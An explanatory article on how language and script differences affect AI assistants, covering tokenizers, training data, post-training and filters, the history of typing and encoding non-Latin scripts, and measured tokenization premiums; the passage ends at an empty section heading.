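# How language and script differences shape the values and failure modes of AI assistants

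## How is an AI assistant made, and where does language enter?

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Each is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that predicts how a text continues, and companies now offer such models in a hundred languages or more. The tools and materials used to build them came mostly from work on English and the Latin alphabet. Researchers have therefore asked whether an assistant used in Hindi, for example, costs the same as in English, answers as accurately, takes the same political positions, shows the same priorities and declines the same requests. Their measurements are easier to understand with some knowledge of how an assistant is made and which language its makers used at each step.

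### From a typed question to an answer

Suppose one person asks in English how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day, and another asks the same question in Hindi: एक वयस्क एक दिन में कितनी पैरासिटामोल ले सकता है? Both want the same fact, and a wrong answer could hurt either of them.

The phone or computer first stores each question as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Under UTF-8, the standard scheme, the English word "dose" takes four bytes and its Hindi counterpart खुराक takes fifteen. A program called a tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. A token can be a single byte, a piece of a word or a whole word, but it must be in the tokenizer's vocabulary, which is a fixed list. Google's Gemma models have a vocabulary of around 250,000 entries. All this happens before the model computes anything, and *Measuring the Tokenization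 Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) bases its audit of what different languages cost on this fact.

The model receives the tokens as a list of numbers. The company running the service usually puts its own instructions before the user's question. According to *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of language skill in 30 languages, those instructions are often in English whatever language the user writes in. The model uses the whole list to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the list and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. Many recent assistants write out some working before they answer. The language of that working (the reasoning language) may differ from the language the user wrote in (the prompt language). Finally, the tokenizer turns the tokens back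 into characters.

Many services add a content filter, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. It may check the question, the answer or both. If it labels a Hindi speaker's question unsafe, the speaker may never see what the assistant would have replied.

### Languages, scripts and resources

Hindi is a language, and Devanagari is the script, or writing system, that its speakers normally use. One language can have several scripts. Iranians, for example, write Persian in a form of the Arabic script, while Tajiks write their closely related variety in Cyrillic. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), a 20-terabyte collection of web text in over a thousand languages, therefore labels text by both language and script. Standard Arabic has one label when it is written in Arabic letters and another when it is written in Latin letters.

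Everyday typing doesn't always fit the labels. Many Hindi speakers type their language in Latin letters (romanised text), as in "ek din mein kitni paracetamol le sakte hain?" Many also use two languages in one message (code-mixing). For example, "mummy ko fever hai, kitni dose safe hai?" has Hindi grammar and four English words. Neither habit is a mistake. Roy and colleagues describe mixing as a standard feature of programming lessons in Bengali, where teachers keep English error names such as "TypeError". Only 62 of their 120 Bengali teaching texts had at least three quarters of their letters in Bengali script.

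Researchers call a language high-resource when a lot of digital text exists for training and low-resource when little does. The table below, drawn from figures that Burkert and colleagues compiled for their 30 languages, offers little evidence that the low-resource languages are the ones with unfamiliar scripts. The last column shows each language's share of pages in an early 2026 crawl from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

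| Language | Script | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | over 1,500 | 41.06 |
| Japanese | Kanji and kana | 125 | 5.72 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 370 | 0.65 |
| Finnish | Latin | 5.5 | 0.37 |
| Thai | Thai | 70 | 0.37 |
| Tamil | Tamil | 85 | 0.049 |
| Tagalog | Latin | 80 | 0.010 |
| Kinyarwanda | Latin | 13 | 0.003 |

Japanese has more pages than French or Spanish, even though it mixes Chinese characters with two syllabaries of its own. Tagalog uses the same alphabet as English but has less than a five-hundredth as many pages as Japanese, partly because Filipinos write so much online in English.

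Yoruba is a similar case. It has more than 50 million speakers, most of them in Nigeria, and its alphabet is Latin with tone marks and dots under some letters. The marks distinguish words that are otherwise spelled the same. *Igbá* is a calabash, *ìgbà* a period of time, *ìgbá* a garden egg and *igba* the number two hundred, yet *Yo-ByT5* (2026) explains that people on social media often type plain "igba" and leave readers to work out which word they mean. Despite the number of speakers, *YoNER* (2026) describes a Yoruba training collection of only about 347 megabytes, drawn from web pages, Wikipedia, news sites and translation data. To enlarge it, the researchers machine-translated more than a gigabyte of English text.

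"Low-resource" is an imprecise label, because a language can have plenty of material for one stage of making an assistant and very little for another. In *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026) object to using it for Persian, which has one corpus of 72.9 billion tokens and several other large ones. They say Persian lacks text that people have labelled for particular purposes, including records of which of two answers a reader prefers.

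### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The training program shows the model a stretch of text and compares its prediction with the token that comes next. If the model gave that token a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is near one and grows as *p* shrinks. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody labels the sentences as true or false. The model learns grammar, facts about paracetamol and common opinions about doctors because they all help it predict text. Each token normally counts equally, so a language that supplies 0.05% of the tokens supplies about 0.05% of the corrections.

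Most of the training text comes from the web, much of it through Common Crawl, whose October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Mortazavi and colleagues report that in the July 2026 crawl, English was the main language of 40.58% of pages, Turkish of 1.35%, Persian of 0.70% and Arabic of 0.65%. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English, and in December 2024 it began asking speakers of other languages to help it find more sites.

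These percentages are approximate. An automatic detector that can recognise 160 languages assigns one main language to each page, and Burkert and colleagues think it probably undercounts several languages with non-Latin scripts. A crawl is also only a sample of the web. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, which tries to estimate the whole web, puts English at about 20% of pages, Chinese at 19% and Hindi at nearly 4%. These estimates differ greatly from the crawl's percentages, but the crawl matters more for how assistants are made, since a model cannot learn from pages that nobody collected.

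Before training, developers strip menus and advertising from the crawled pages, drop pages that look like junk and remove duplicates, which shifts the balance of languages. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) measured *HPLT 3.0*, their open collection of some 30 trillion tokens, and several other collections with the same tokenizer. English made up 55% of HPLT 3.0 and 78% of the two FineWeb collections together. Part of the 78% is probably due to a difference in cleaning. Developers removed duplicates from the English FineWeb only within each crawl, so a page that appeared in ten crawls could be kept ten times, but they removed duplicates from FineWeb2, which holds the other languages, across all crawls. Subject matter also varies by language. In as many as 25 of the smaller HPLT 3.0 languages, many of them African, more than half the documents come from biblical websites.

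The mix of languages in a particular model's training text is usually a trade secret. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it by having each open model write 100,000 passages from only a start marker and identifying the language of each passage. English made up 92% of the passages from Meta's Llama 3.1, 75% from Google's Gemma 3 and 73% from Alibaba's Qwen 3, with another 23% of the Qwen passages in Chinese. English made up 43% of their own sample of Common Crawl. Hindi is counted under "others", which covers every language outside the ten most common and made up 1.7% of the Llama passages and 1.0% of the Qwen ones. To check the method, they applied it to Llama 2, whose language proportions Meta had published, and found a rank correlation of about 0.8. A rank correlation tests whether the languages come out in the right order, so the exact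 percentages are less certain than the dominance of English.

The proportions that developers do publish vary widely. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a technical report on a family of models built chiefly for Chinese and English, gives 4% for all other languages combined. The developers tried different mixtures and found that lower-quality text in languages such as Arabic or Japanese could lower scores on their Chinese and English tests. Apertus, an open model from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre, is at the other end of the range. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English.

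### Post-training

A pretrained model continues text. Given the paracetamol question, it might produce five more questions, because questions on the web often come in lists. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Apertus is a convenient example because its developers published every step.

The team began with roughly four million example requests, each with a good reply for the model to imitate. More than half belong to categories that the team labelled multilingual or regional. Some 46,000 concern Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers, and some 7,300 are in African languages, so the proportions follow the team's priorities and contacts more than the number of speakers. In another thousand examples, the question and answer are in a language other than English, but the reasoning is in English. The team chose these hoping that skills would carry over between languages.

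The next step was training on preferences, in which people, or a model standing in for them, indicate which of several answers to a request are better. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used a reward model, a program that scores answers, trained on 26 million comparisons. The partly trained Apertus wrote ten answers to each request. Any candidate answer then received a value equal to the share of those ten that it matched or beat, so an answer scoring at least as well as eight of them got 0.8. Training made answers with high values more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The reward model was adapted from Llama 3.1, so that model's heavily English training text could influence Apertus as well.

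A general quality score is of little use on ideologically contested questions, because people disagree about what a good answer is. For about 73,000 such requests, the team had a language model judge the answers against the Swiss AI Charter, a set of written principles. Another 226 example answers illustrated the charter directly.

Few assistants get this much material in other languages. In April 2026, *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues) still described post-training as "predominantly English-centric". The datasets that developers share are also mostly in English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English-only sets make up 57.4% of the volume on Hugging Face, the main site where developers exchange datasets of every kind. Chinese has 14.3% of the world's speakers but only 1.0% of the volume.

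Post-training shapes how an assistant responds and what it won't do. Asked the paracetamol question, an assistant might state the daily maximum and trust the user with it, or it might insist that they consult a doctor first. The priorities visible in such replies are the assistant's expressed values, a term that leaves open whether the model actually holds values. Declining a request is a refusal, and declining a harmless one, such as this question, is an over-refusal.

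### Filters and tests

The makers of content filters face the same shortage of examples. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) note in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that the training data for two recent filters, PolyGuard (17 languages) and Qwen3Guard (119), relies substantially on machine-translated English safety examples.

Tests often have the same origin. Penedo and colleagues tried 197 of them in nine languages other than English and kept 84. They found that many existing tests are machine translations and that some still have English words in the questions. Even a flawless translation keeps the subject matter of the original. Takase and Honda point out that MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has sections on US history and US law. Testers commonly use a second language model to grade open-ended answers, and that model has to be good at the language too. Burkert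 and colleagues avoided this requirement by having each model translate an English text into the other language and back, so that their judges compared two English texts.

An English-centred choice can affect the answer to the Hindi speaker's question at six stages. The encoding sets how many bytes the question takes up, and the tokenizer sets how many pieces the model has to process. The training data determines how much Hindi text about medicines the model has learned from, and post-training determines whose idea of a good answer it imitates. A filter trained on translated English may block the reply or let a dangerous one through, and a translated test may miss a fault or report one that isn't there. Some of these choices are much easier to undo than others. A developer can replace a filter or a test while the assistant is running, but changing the tokenizer usually requires a lot of new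 training.

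## How did earlier machines handle writing that is not Latin?

The bytes that today's tokenizers cut up follow a 1992 standard, which its designers had to keep compatible with equipment built for English. Engineers had been making similar compromises since the telegraph. Telegraphs, typewriters and early computers each had a small, fixed set of signals or keys, and people who wrote in Chinese, Thai or Arabic had to fit their writing into it. They sometimes left characters out, altered their shapes, or sent a code in place of each character.

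### Characters as numbers

In Morse code, an operator sends each letter of the English alphabet as one to four short or long pulses. Chinese has tens of thousands of characters, far too many for each to have a short signal. In 1871 the Frenchman Septime Viguier assigned a four-digit number to each character in common use. He built on an earlier code that Det Kgl. Bibliotek, the Danish royal library, credits to the Dane H.C.F.C. Schjellerup. According to *The Race to Type in Chinese* (Chatwin, 2025), Viguier's code covered about 6,800 characters, which left some 3,000 numbers free for the special vocabulary of particular businesses.

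In later editions of the Chinese telegraph code, 中 is 0022 and 文 is 2429, so an operator sent the word 中文 ("written Chinese") as 0022 2429. A clerk at each end had to look the numbers up or know them by heart, which English didn't require. Morse code uses five pulses for every digit, so each character took twenty. The English word "water" takes ten, half as many as 水, which means the same.

### Typewriters

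A typewriter needs a piece of metal type for every shape it prints. The Thai script has 87 characters, including 44 consonants as well as vowel signs, tone marks, numerals and other symbols. In 1891 Edwin McFarland, the Bangkok-born son of an American missionary, adapted an American machine that had separate keys for capital and small letters and therefore an unusually large keyboard, with 84 keys in seven rows (Koanantakool, 1993, *The Keyboard Layouts and Input Method of the Thai Language*). McFarland still left out two consonants, ฃ and ฅ. Other letters already spelled the same sounds (Bangkok Post, *Key development*), so Thais could manage without them. The typewriter hastened their disappearance, and both are now obsolete.

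The machine also changed some Thai spellings. Thai vowel signs and tone marks can sit above or below a consonant, but the machine could print them only at fixed heights, so two marks that belonged at the same height couldn't share a consonant. Thais therefore gave up the spelling เก็่ง and now write เก่ง.

Later attempts to improve the Thai keyboard show how hard it is to change equipment that people have learned to use. In 1966 an engineer, Sarit Pattajoti, calculated that the usual layout gave the right hand about 70% of the work. He designed a more balanced layout that was about 27% faster, and the cabinet made it the official standard. But most typists kept using the old layout, and in 1988 the national standards institute adopted the old layout for computers. Koanantakool notes that a computer, unlike a typewriter, can easily offer both.

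Arabic has only 28 letters, but most take up to four shapes, depending on whether they join the letter before, the letter after, both or neither. In 1899, Salim Haddad, a portrait painter working in Cairo, patented a set of 55 shapes for typing Arabic, with at most two for each letter. *The Invention of the Arabic Typewriter*, a post on a forum for type designers, explains that two could be enough because typed letters can overlap, so the line joining two letters can belong entirely to the first.

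Haddad's letters therefore stayed joined, but they looked odd. *A Case of Multiple Identities* (Scott Deuchar, 2023) compares a sample printed in a Cairo magazine to the clumsy handwriting of a foreigner or a child. A journal edited by a calligrapher complained that typewriter prototypes distorted the alphabet. Disconnected letters are more often a computer fault. *Encoding Multilingualism* (Dombrowski, Goregaokar and colleagues) describes "Arabic" translations, some of them in official documents, in which every letter is separate because the software or the font lacks the rules for joining them.

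Chinese was the hardest case. In 1888 the American missionary Devello Sheffield designed a machine like a small round table, with 4,662 characters arranged in rings, but it never went on sale. A later machine by the Chinese engineer Qi Xuan had 4,200 whole characters and 1,327 parts that a typist could combine into rarer ones. Chinese typewriters went on sale in the late 1920s, but a typist still had to find each character on a large tray or cylinder. On the writer Lin Yutang's MingKwai typewriter, a few keystrokes brought up a short list of characters in a small window, and the typist picked one. It never went into production, but nearly everyone who types Chinese today chooses characters from a list in much the same way.

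### Typing as search

Early electric machines represented characters with numbers, as the telegraph had. In the late 1940s IBM demonstrated a Chinese typewriter designed by Chung-Chin Kao, on which the operator typed a four-digit code for each character. The demonstrator, Lois Liu, had to memorise the codes. In letters from 1944, Kao and an American typesetting company estimated that an operator would need two months to learn 1,000 codes and a third month to become proficient.

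Samuel Caldwell, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took another approach with his Sinotype of 1959. His Chinese students had told him that people write the strokes of a character in a set order. According to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *80,000-plus characters, one keyboard*, Caldwell realised that the machine could use the strokes as an address to find the finished character in its memory. The typist needed to enter only enough strokes to rule out all the other characters. The Computer History Museum's *Creating the Chinese Computer* (2024) reports that the American government gave the project money, hoping to use the machine for propaganda.

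For two decades engineers also tried special hardware, including number pads, pointing devices and keyboards with hundreds of keys. A large keyboard lets the typist press one key for one character, but few people can use it without looking. *Handling Chinese Characters on Computers* (Unger, 2024), a review of three histories, cites Japanese research from the 1970s and 1980s showing that touch-typing gets harder to learn as a keyboard gains keys. Speed and accuracy fall beyond about 47 keys, roughly the number on an ordinary American keyboard.

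By the early 1980s the ordinary keyboard had become standard for typing Chinese, and developers competed on software instead. An input method is a program that turns a sequence of keystrokes into a character. Chatwin gives four codes for 电 ("electricity"), each from a different program: DDDD, KZVV, NY and JNV. The last comes from Wubi, which assigns parts of characters to keys. Most people now type the sound in pinyin, the official Latin spelling of Mandarin, and choose from a list. "Dian" fits many characters besides 电, but "diannao" ("computer") is much less ambiguous, so programs became far more useful once they could match whole words.

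Chinese characters were hard to store as well as to type. A computer needed a picture of each one, and the 8,000 most common took up 256 kilobytes, or 32 bytes each for a grid of 16 by 16 dots. The Apple II, one of the first widely sold home computers, could hold a fifth of that. Engineers in China also had to modify printers to make the printed characters legible.

### ASCII and its rivals

In the 1960s American engineers agreed on ASCII, a standard that gives each character a seven-bit number. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible numbers. Control signals such as "new line" use 33 of them, which leaves 95 for the English alphabet, digits, punctuation and the space. ASCII has no number for é or for the Thai letter ก.

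Computers soon stored characters in eight-bit bytes, which provided another 128 numbers. Countries and companies assigned these numbers to different characters. Byte 196 stood for Ä in the usual Western European encoding, for Д in Microsoft's Cyrillic one and for ฤ in the Thai standard. Anyone who opened a file with the wrong encoding saw gibberish. The Russian greeting Привет, for example, came out as Ïðèâåò. Dombrowski and colleagues mention someone who addressed a letter to a Russian friend by hand-copying such gibberish from a screen. The Russian post office decoded the address and delivered the letter.

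*Computers and the Thai Language* (Koanantakool, Karoonboonyanan and Wutiwiwatchai, 2009) counts at least 20 encodings in use in Thailand by 1984, partly because manufacturers kept their systems incompatible to hold on to customers. The government set a standard in 1986, and every computer company followed it within a year. Thai was a fairly easy case, since its 87 characters fit into the upper 128 values of a byte. Chinese and Japanese needed at least two bytes for most characters. Most encodings covered the Latin alphabet and at most one other script, so a document that combined Thai, Russian and Arabic was very hard to produce.

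### Unicode and the merging of characters

In 1988 Joseph Becker, a computer scientist at Xerox, proposed a single encoding for all living languages and called it Unicode. Each character would have a 16-bit number, which allows for 65,536 characters. His proposal included a ranking of scripts by the wealth of the countries that used them, which gave Latin 68%, the Arabic script 3% and the Devanagari family 1%. Given those figures, few companies would have paid to support most scripts one at a time. But a company that adopted Unicode for its largest markets had already done much of the work needed to support the others.

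To fit everything into 16 bits, Unicode's designers merged the Chinese characters that Chinese, Japanese and Korean share, even where their printed shapes differ, a process called Han unification. For example, the character 骨 ("bone") has a small corner inside its upper part, on the left in mainland Chinese print and on the right in Japanese. Unicode has one number for both shapes, and the font determines which appears. The designers argued that an encoding should record characters and leave their appearance to fonts, much as it uses one number for both common ways of printing a small "g".

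Critics could answer that Unicode doesn't treat European scripts this way. Latin A, Greek Α and Cyrillic А look identical but have separate numbers. They are kept apart for practical reasons, such as converting older files without losing information, but the merging still mainly affected East Asian writing. Steven Searle, a critic quoted by Dombrowski and colleagues, claimed in 2004 that Unicode's original 16-bit range made it impossible to digitise Japanese public records, because only about 12,000 of its characters were usable for Japanese. Dombrowski and colleagues reply that the missing characters weren't in any existing standard, and that Unicode had included every character in Japan's own standards. Searle's complaint is therefore partly about the older Japanese standards. The objection to merged shapes is harder to dismiss, because a plain text file still doesn't record whether the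 reader should see the Chinese or the Japanese form.

A rival international standard had room for more than 679 million characters. American computer makers rejected it as too complicated, and in 1991 its sponsors rebuilt it around Unicode. Unicode's original sixteen bits per character proved too few, so its designers extended the range in 1996. Version 15.1, released in 2023, has 149,813 characters, of which 97,680 are Chinese.

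### UTF-8

Unicode gives each character a number, which a computer has to store as bytes. In 1992 Ken Thompson and Rob Pike, programmers at Bell Labs, designed UTF-8 to do this. They gave the 128 ASCII characters one byte each, with the same values as before, so every existing ASCII file was valid UTF-8. Numbers from 128 to 2,047 take two bytes, numbers from 2,048 to 65,535 take three, and anything higher takes four.

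The opening bits of the first byte indicate how many bytes the character takes up. The Thai letter ก, for example, has the number 3,585, which in binary is 0000111000000001. UTF-8 splits this into groups of four, six and six bits. It puts 1110 before the first group, which marks a three-byte character, and 10 before each of the others. The result is 11100000 10111000 10000001, or 224, 184 and 129 in decimal.

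| Script | Example letter | Bytes of the letter | Word for "water" | Bytes in the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin (English) | a | 97 | water | 5 |
| Cyrillic (Russian) | д | 208, 180 | вода | 8 |
| Arabic | د | 216, 175 | ماء | 6 |
| Devanagari (Hindi) | ख | 224, 164, 150 | पानी | 12 |
| Thai | ก | 224, 184, 129 | น้ำ | 9 |
| Ethiopic (Amharic) | መ | 225, 136, 152 | ውሃ | 6 |
| Chinese | 中 | 228, 184, 173 | 水 | 3 |

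A character's length in bytes depends only on its place in Unicode's list. The 1,920 two-byte places include those for accented Latin letters, Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic. Devanagari starts soon after them, at number 2,304, so its characters take three bytes. Most Chinese characters also take three, but some rare ones take four, including 𠮷, which some Japanese families use to write the surname Yoshida.

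More bytes per character don't always mean more bytes per word. Chinese needs fewer bytes than English for "water" because it uses one character instead of five letters. Hindi and Thai need more, since they spell words out and use three bytes for each sign. Their text also grew when they switched to UTF-8, the universal standard, while English text stayed the same size. The Thai encoding of 1986 stored น้ำ ("water") in three bytes, and UTF-8 needs nine.

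A language can be hard to use on a computer even when Unicode includes its characters. Urdu readers prefer Nastaliq, a style of the Arabic script in which words descend diagonally. The first digital Nastaliq typeface, made in 1981, needed more than 20,000 shapes and ran on only one manufacturer's equipment, so most Urdu publishers relied on handwritten pages until the late 1990s. Microsoft Word handled right-to-left languages badly until 2016. The Unicode Consortium now calls languages that software supports poorly "digitally disadvantaged". As Dombrowski and colleagues define the term, such a language may lack Unicode characters, fonts, keyboards, a spell-checker or text for training language models. The term is broader than "low-resource", which refers only to a shortage of digital text.

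### Whose problem was it?

In *The Chinese Typewriter* (2017) and *The Chinese Computer* (2024), the Stanford historian Thomas Mullaney argues that Chinese writing became "a problem" only when engineers built machines around the Latin alphabet and then blamed other scripts for not fitting. He calls the machines' supposed neutrality a "false universalism". Some Chinese reformers agreed that the script was at fault. In 1918 the professor Qian Xuantong called for abolishing Chinese characters.

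He also argues that the workarounds became strengths. People who type Chinese have long relied on software that searches memory and predicts the next word, and much of the world now writes this way on phones. In his account, Western companies adopted changes that engineers elsewhere had made out of necessity. He even writes that China and the non-Western world "saved" the Western-designed computer from its limitations.

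Good evidence, some of it from outside China, supports the claim that engineers treated Latin as the normal case. ASCII had no room for any other script. Some early Thai systems worked in ways nobody would have chosen when designing for Thai. IBM's early Thai printers needed the equivalent of four passes for each line, and one system required operators to enter all the upper vowels and tone marks first, then the consonants, then the lower vowels.

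Mullaney's larger claim is weaker. Unger objects that his list of rescuing inventions mixes different kinds of things. Software that joins Arabic letters concerns display and has little to do with typing Chinese, while predictive text is useful in any language. Unger finds no evidence that Chinese input methods were necessary for these inventions to appear. Chatwin admires both books but thinks the ending comes close to the cultural triumphalism that Mullaney criticises.

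They also disagree about speed. Mullaney emphasizes a Wubi typist who copied a speech at 221.9 characters a minute in a 2013 competition, a rate he equates with more than 200 English words. Unger points out that a common Chinese word averages about 1.7 characters, which lowers the rate to about 130 words. He adds that copying differs from composing, and that Mullaney pays little attention to how long such a system takes to learn. Unger himself suggests that many computer applications in China could work without characters, and he doubts that input methods have solved as much as Mullaney believes.

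David Moser, who has written a history of modern Chinese, argued in reply to an earlier article by Mullaney that people who described a difficulty weren't necessarily wrong just because it was later overcome. He mentions educated adults who forget how to write characters by hand. Mullaney answers that China's 900 million internet users are obviously writing something. Both can be right, since recognising a character on a list and writing it by hand are separate skills.

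Unger is harshest about the second book in his review, Jing Tsu's *Kingdom of Characters* (2022). He accuses Tsu of confusing characters with words and of showing little interest in Chinese languages other than Mandarin. He prefers the third, Uluğ Kuzuoğlu's *Codes of Modernity* (2023), although he thinks Kuzuoğlu exaggerates in treating writing systems as political constructs. Kuzuoğlu asks of histories like Mullaney's, "At what point does celebration morph into fetishization?" He points out that campaigners in the 1930s wanted Latin spellings for all the languages of China, whereas pinyin spells only Mandarin. Someone who grew up speaking Cantonese has to learn Mandarin to type with it. Mullaney accepts this and calls pinyin input a tool of state nationalism. Pinyin input successfully worked around the difficulty of typing Chinese characters, but it also gave Mandarin an advantage over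 China's other languages.

### What AI assistants inherit

The Stanford account of Mullaney's book presents Chinese predictive typing as a step toward today's language models. By the 1990s, Chinese input programs were good at guessing the next character. But in 1951, eight years before the Sinotype, the American mathematician Claude Shannon had already published experiments in which people guessed the next letter of an English text, so the resemblance doesn't establish that language models descend from Chinese typing. *John Cayley reviews The Chinese Computer* more cautiously calls typing through an input method "analogous" to prompting a language model.

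Developers have built safety training mostly from English examples, much as typewriter makers built keyboards for English letters, and in both cases the people who fit the default have little reason to notice it. But McFarland dropped two letters because he ran out of keys, and no such limit stops developers from adding Hindi safety examples. Gaps in safety training are also harder to spot than a missing letter, which a Thai typist could see at once. A Hindi speaker can't tell from a single answer whether the assistant would have been more careful in English, so researchers have to ask the same questions in both languages and compare the results.

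Many current tokenizers still start from the 256 possible byte values and build longer tokens from byte sequences that are common in their training text. The Thai letter ก reaches them as three bytes, 224, 184 and 129, which become a single token only if the training text contained enough Thai.

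## Why do some languages need more tokens?

Developers choose a tokenizer's vocabulary before they train the model, and most use a program that picks out common byte sequences from sample text. The sample is usually mostly English, so most of the tokens are English words or pieces of them, and text in other languages breaks into more tokens.

### Byte-pair encoding

The usual method is byte-pair encoding, which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way of compressing files. It works as follows:

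1. Put the 256 possible bytes in the vocabulary, and split the training text into single bytes.
2. Count every pair of neighbouring tokens.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new token, add it to the vocabulary, and replace the pair wherever it occurs.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the vocabulary is full.

To tokenize a new text, the program applies the same merges in the same order.

Suppose the training text contains "hello" nine times and the Hindi greeting नमस्ते ("namaste") once. The Hindi word has six Unicode characters: four consonants, a vowel sign, and a mark that removes a vowel. Each character takes three bytes, so the word takes 18.

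| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | Tokens in "hello" | Tokens in नमस्ते |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 5 | 18 |
| 1 | h + e | 9 | 4 | 18 |
| 2 | he + l | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | hel + l | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| 4 | hell + o | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| 5 | 224 + 164 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| 6 | 224 + 165 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

If the vocabulary has room for only four merges, the English greeting becomes a single token and the Hindi one stays at 18 tokens. The fifth merge joins the two bytes that begin four of the Hindi characters, without completing any of them. The program would need 13 merges to turn नमस्ते into one token, compared with four for "hello". But if the Hindi word occurred nine times and the English word once, the first 13 merges would all be used on the Hindi word, and "hello" would stay at five tokens. Whether a word becomes a single token therefore depends on both how many merges its bytes require and how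 often the word occurs.

Real vocabularies have room for tens or hundreds of thousands of merges, but the same competition determines which merges they include. The tokenizer of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has a single token for the Japanese name ゼウス ("Zeus") but needs three for 言 ("say"), a far more common word.

Most tokenizers also cut the text into words first, so that no merge can join parts of two words. GPT-2's rule treats a word as an unbroken run of letters, and many developers copied it. But Unicode classes the vowel signs of Hindi as marks rather than letters, so the rule cuts नमस्ते into four pieces (नमस, ्, त and े). No amount of Hindi training text can bring it below four tokens.

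Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026, *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*) ran into this problem while building a tokenizer for English and Nepali, which also uses Devanagari. Nepali words took about 4.4 tokens each. They assumed that they had too little Nepali text, but adding more, twice, made no difference. When they later varied the Nepali share of the text from 5% to 95%, the number of tokens per word changed by only 1.7%. They then trained two tokenizers that differed only in whether the rule let marks count as part of a word. Nepali took 4.78 tokens per word when marks didn't count and 1.58 when they did. English took 2% more tokens when marks counted, because Nepali words then filled some of the vocabulary that English had used.

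GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, already had a rule that keeps the marks. But Regmi and colleagues found the letters-only rule in 63% of the 1,345 popular text-generating models they classified on Hugging Face. The rule does no harm in a model that only handles English. They also checked 17 languages that write vowels as marks on consonants, and the rule affected all of them, Thai most of all.

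### Measuring the premium

Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, introduced the standard measure of these differences, the tokenization premium. It compares the same text in two languages:

P(L) = N(L) / N(English)

N is the number of tokens a tokenizer produces. A premium of 1 means that a language needs as many tokens as English, and a premium of 4 means four times as many. The comparison used FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 sentences that human translators have put into 200 languages. With each of the 17 tokenizers tested, some languages needed at least four times as many tokens as others. Shan, a language of Myanmar, had the highest premium under OpenAI's tokenizers. One Shan word for "you" is a consonant with three marks, and GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into nine tokens.

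In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) repeated the measurement for ten tokenizers on 997 FLORES sentences. The table gives some of the premiums they measured.

| Language | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vocabulary size* | *50,256* | *100,256* | *127,040* | *199,998* |
| Chinese (simplified) | 3.19 | 1.89 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
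| Vietnamese | 4.60 | 2.47 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Urdu | 6.33 | 4.43 | 3.13 | 1.68 |
| Hindi | 7.51 | 4.83 | 2.56 | 1.59 |
| Bengali | 9.70 | 5.89 | 5.85 | 1.72 |
| Telugu | 13.18 | 8.44 | 8.44 | 1.96 |
| Shan | 19.09 | 15.33 | 15.13 | 8.10 |

OpenAI's premiums fell a long way between GPT-2 and GPT-4o, though Shan still needs eight times as many tokens as English. Not every developer's tokenizer improved as much. On their 120 Python lessons, Roy and colleagues measured a Bengali premium of 1.56 with GPT-4o's tokenizer, 4.50 with Qwen2.5's and 4.44 with that of Mistral 7B, an early model from the French company Mistral. Anyone can download the last two models and run them offline, but a student who does so to avoid paying OpenAI gets a tokenizer that is much less efficient for Bengali. The premium might be even higher for ordinary Bengali prose, because the lessons keep Python's error names in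 English. Among the short phrases, the GPT-4o premium was 1.65 overall but 2.11 for those written almost entirely in Bengali script.

African languages show even larger differences between tokenizers. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) compared 11 tokenizers on FLORES sentences. Amharic and Tigrinya, which use the Ethiopic script, had an average premium of 2.65 under Gemma 4 and 7 to 9 under most other tokenizers. Somide writes that all the others fell in that range, but the paper's figures show a premium of 3.24 for Llama 4. Under GPT-4o's tokenizer, the highest premium was 8.92, for Bambara written in N'Ko, a West African script.

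Somide calculates premiums differently from Petrov and colleagues, dividing a language's tokens per word by English's tokens per word. The two methods give the same result only if both languages use the same number of words for the same text. Zulu often puts into one word what English puts into several, so a count per word overstates its premium. Somide's premium for Zulu under GPT-4o's tokenizer is 2.26. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, divided the total numbers of tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and got 1.62 with the same tokenizer. For Hausa, Somide's premium is the lower one, at 1.35 against Câmara's 2.15. Some of the disagreement must come from the different texts they used. Câmara founded a company that develops language models for the same markets, but anyone can check the counts because the texts and tokenizers are public.

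Very low premiums can be misleading too. Churchill and Skiena report a premium of 0.29 for Chinese under the tokenizer of T5, an older Google model. They suggest that its vocabulary must include many Chinese characters, but their own inventory lists only ten three-byte characters. The tokenizer more likely replaces whole stretches of Chinese with a single "unknown" token, which keeps the token count low but loses the text. Petrov and colleagues excluded languages in which this happened to more than a tenth of the characters.

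### Script and other causes

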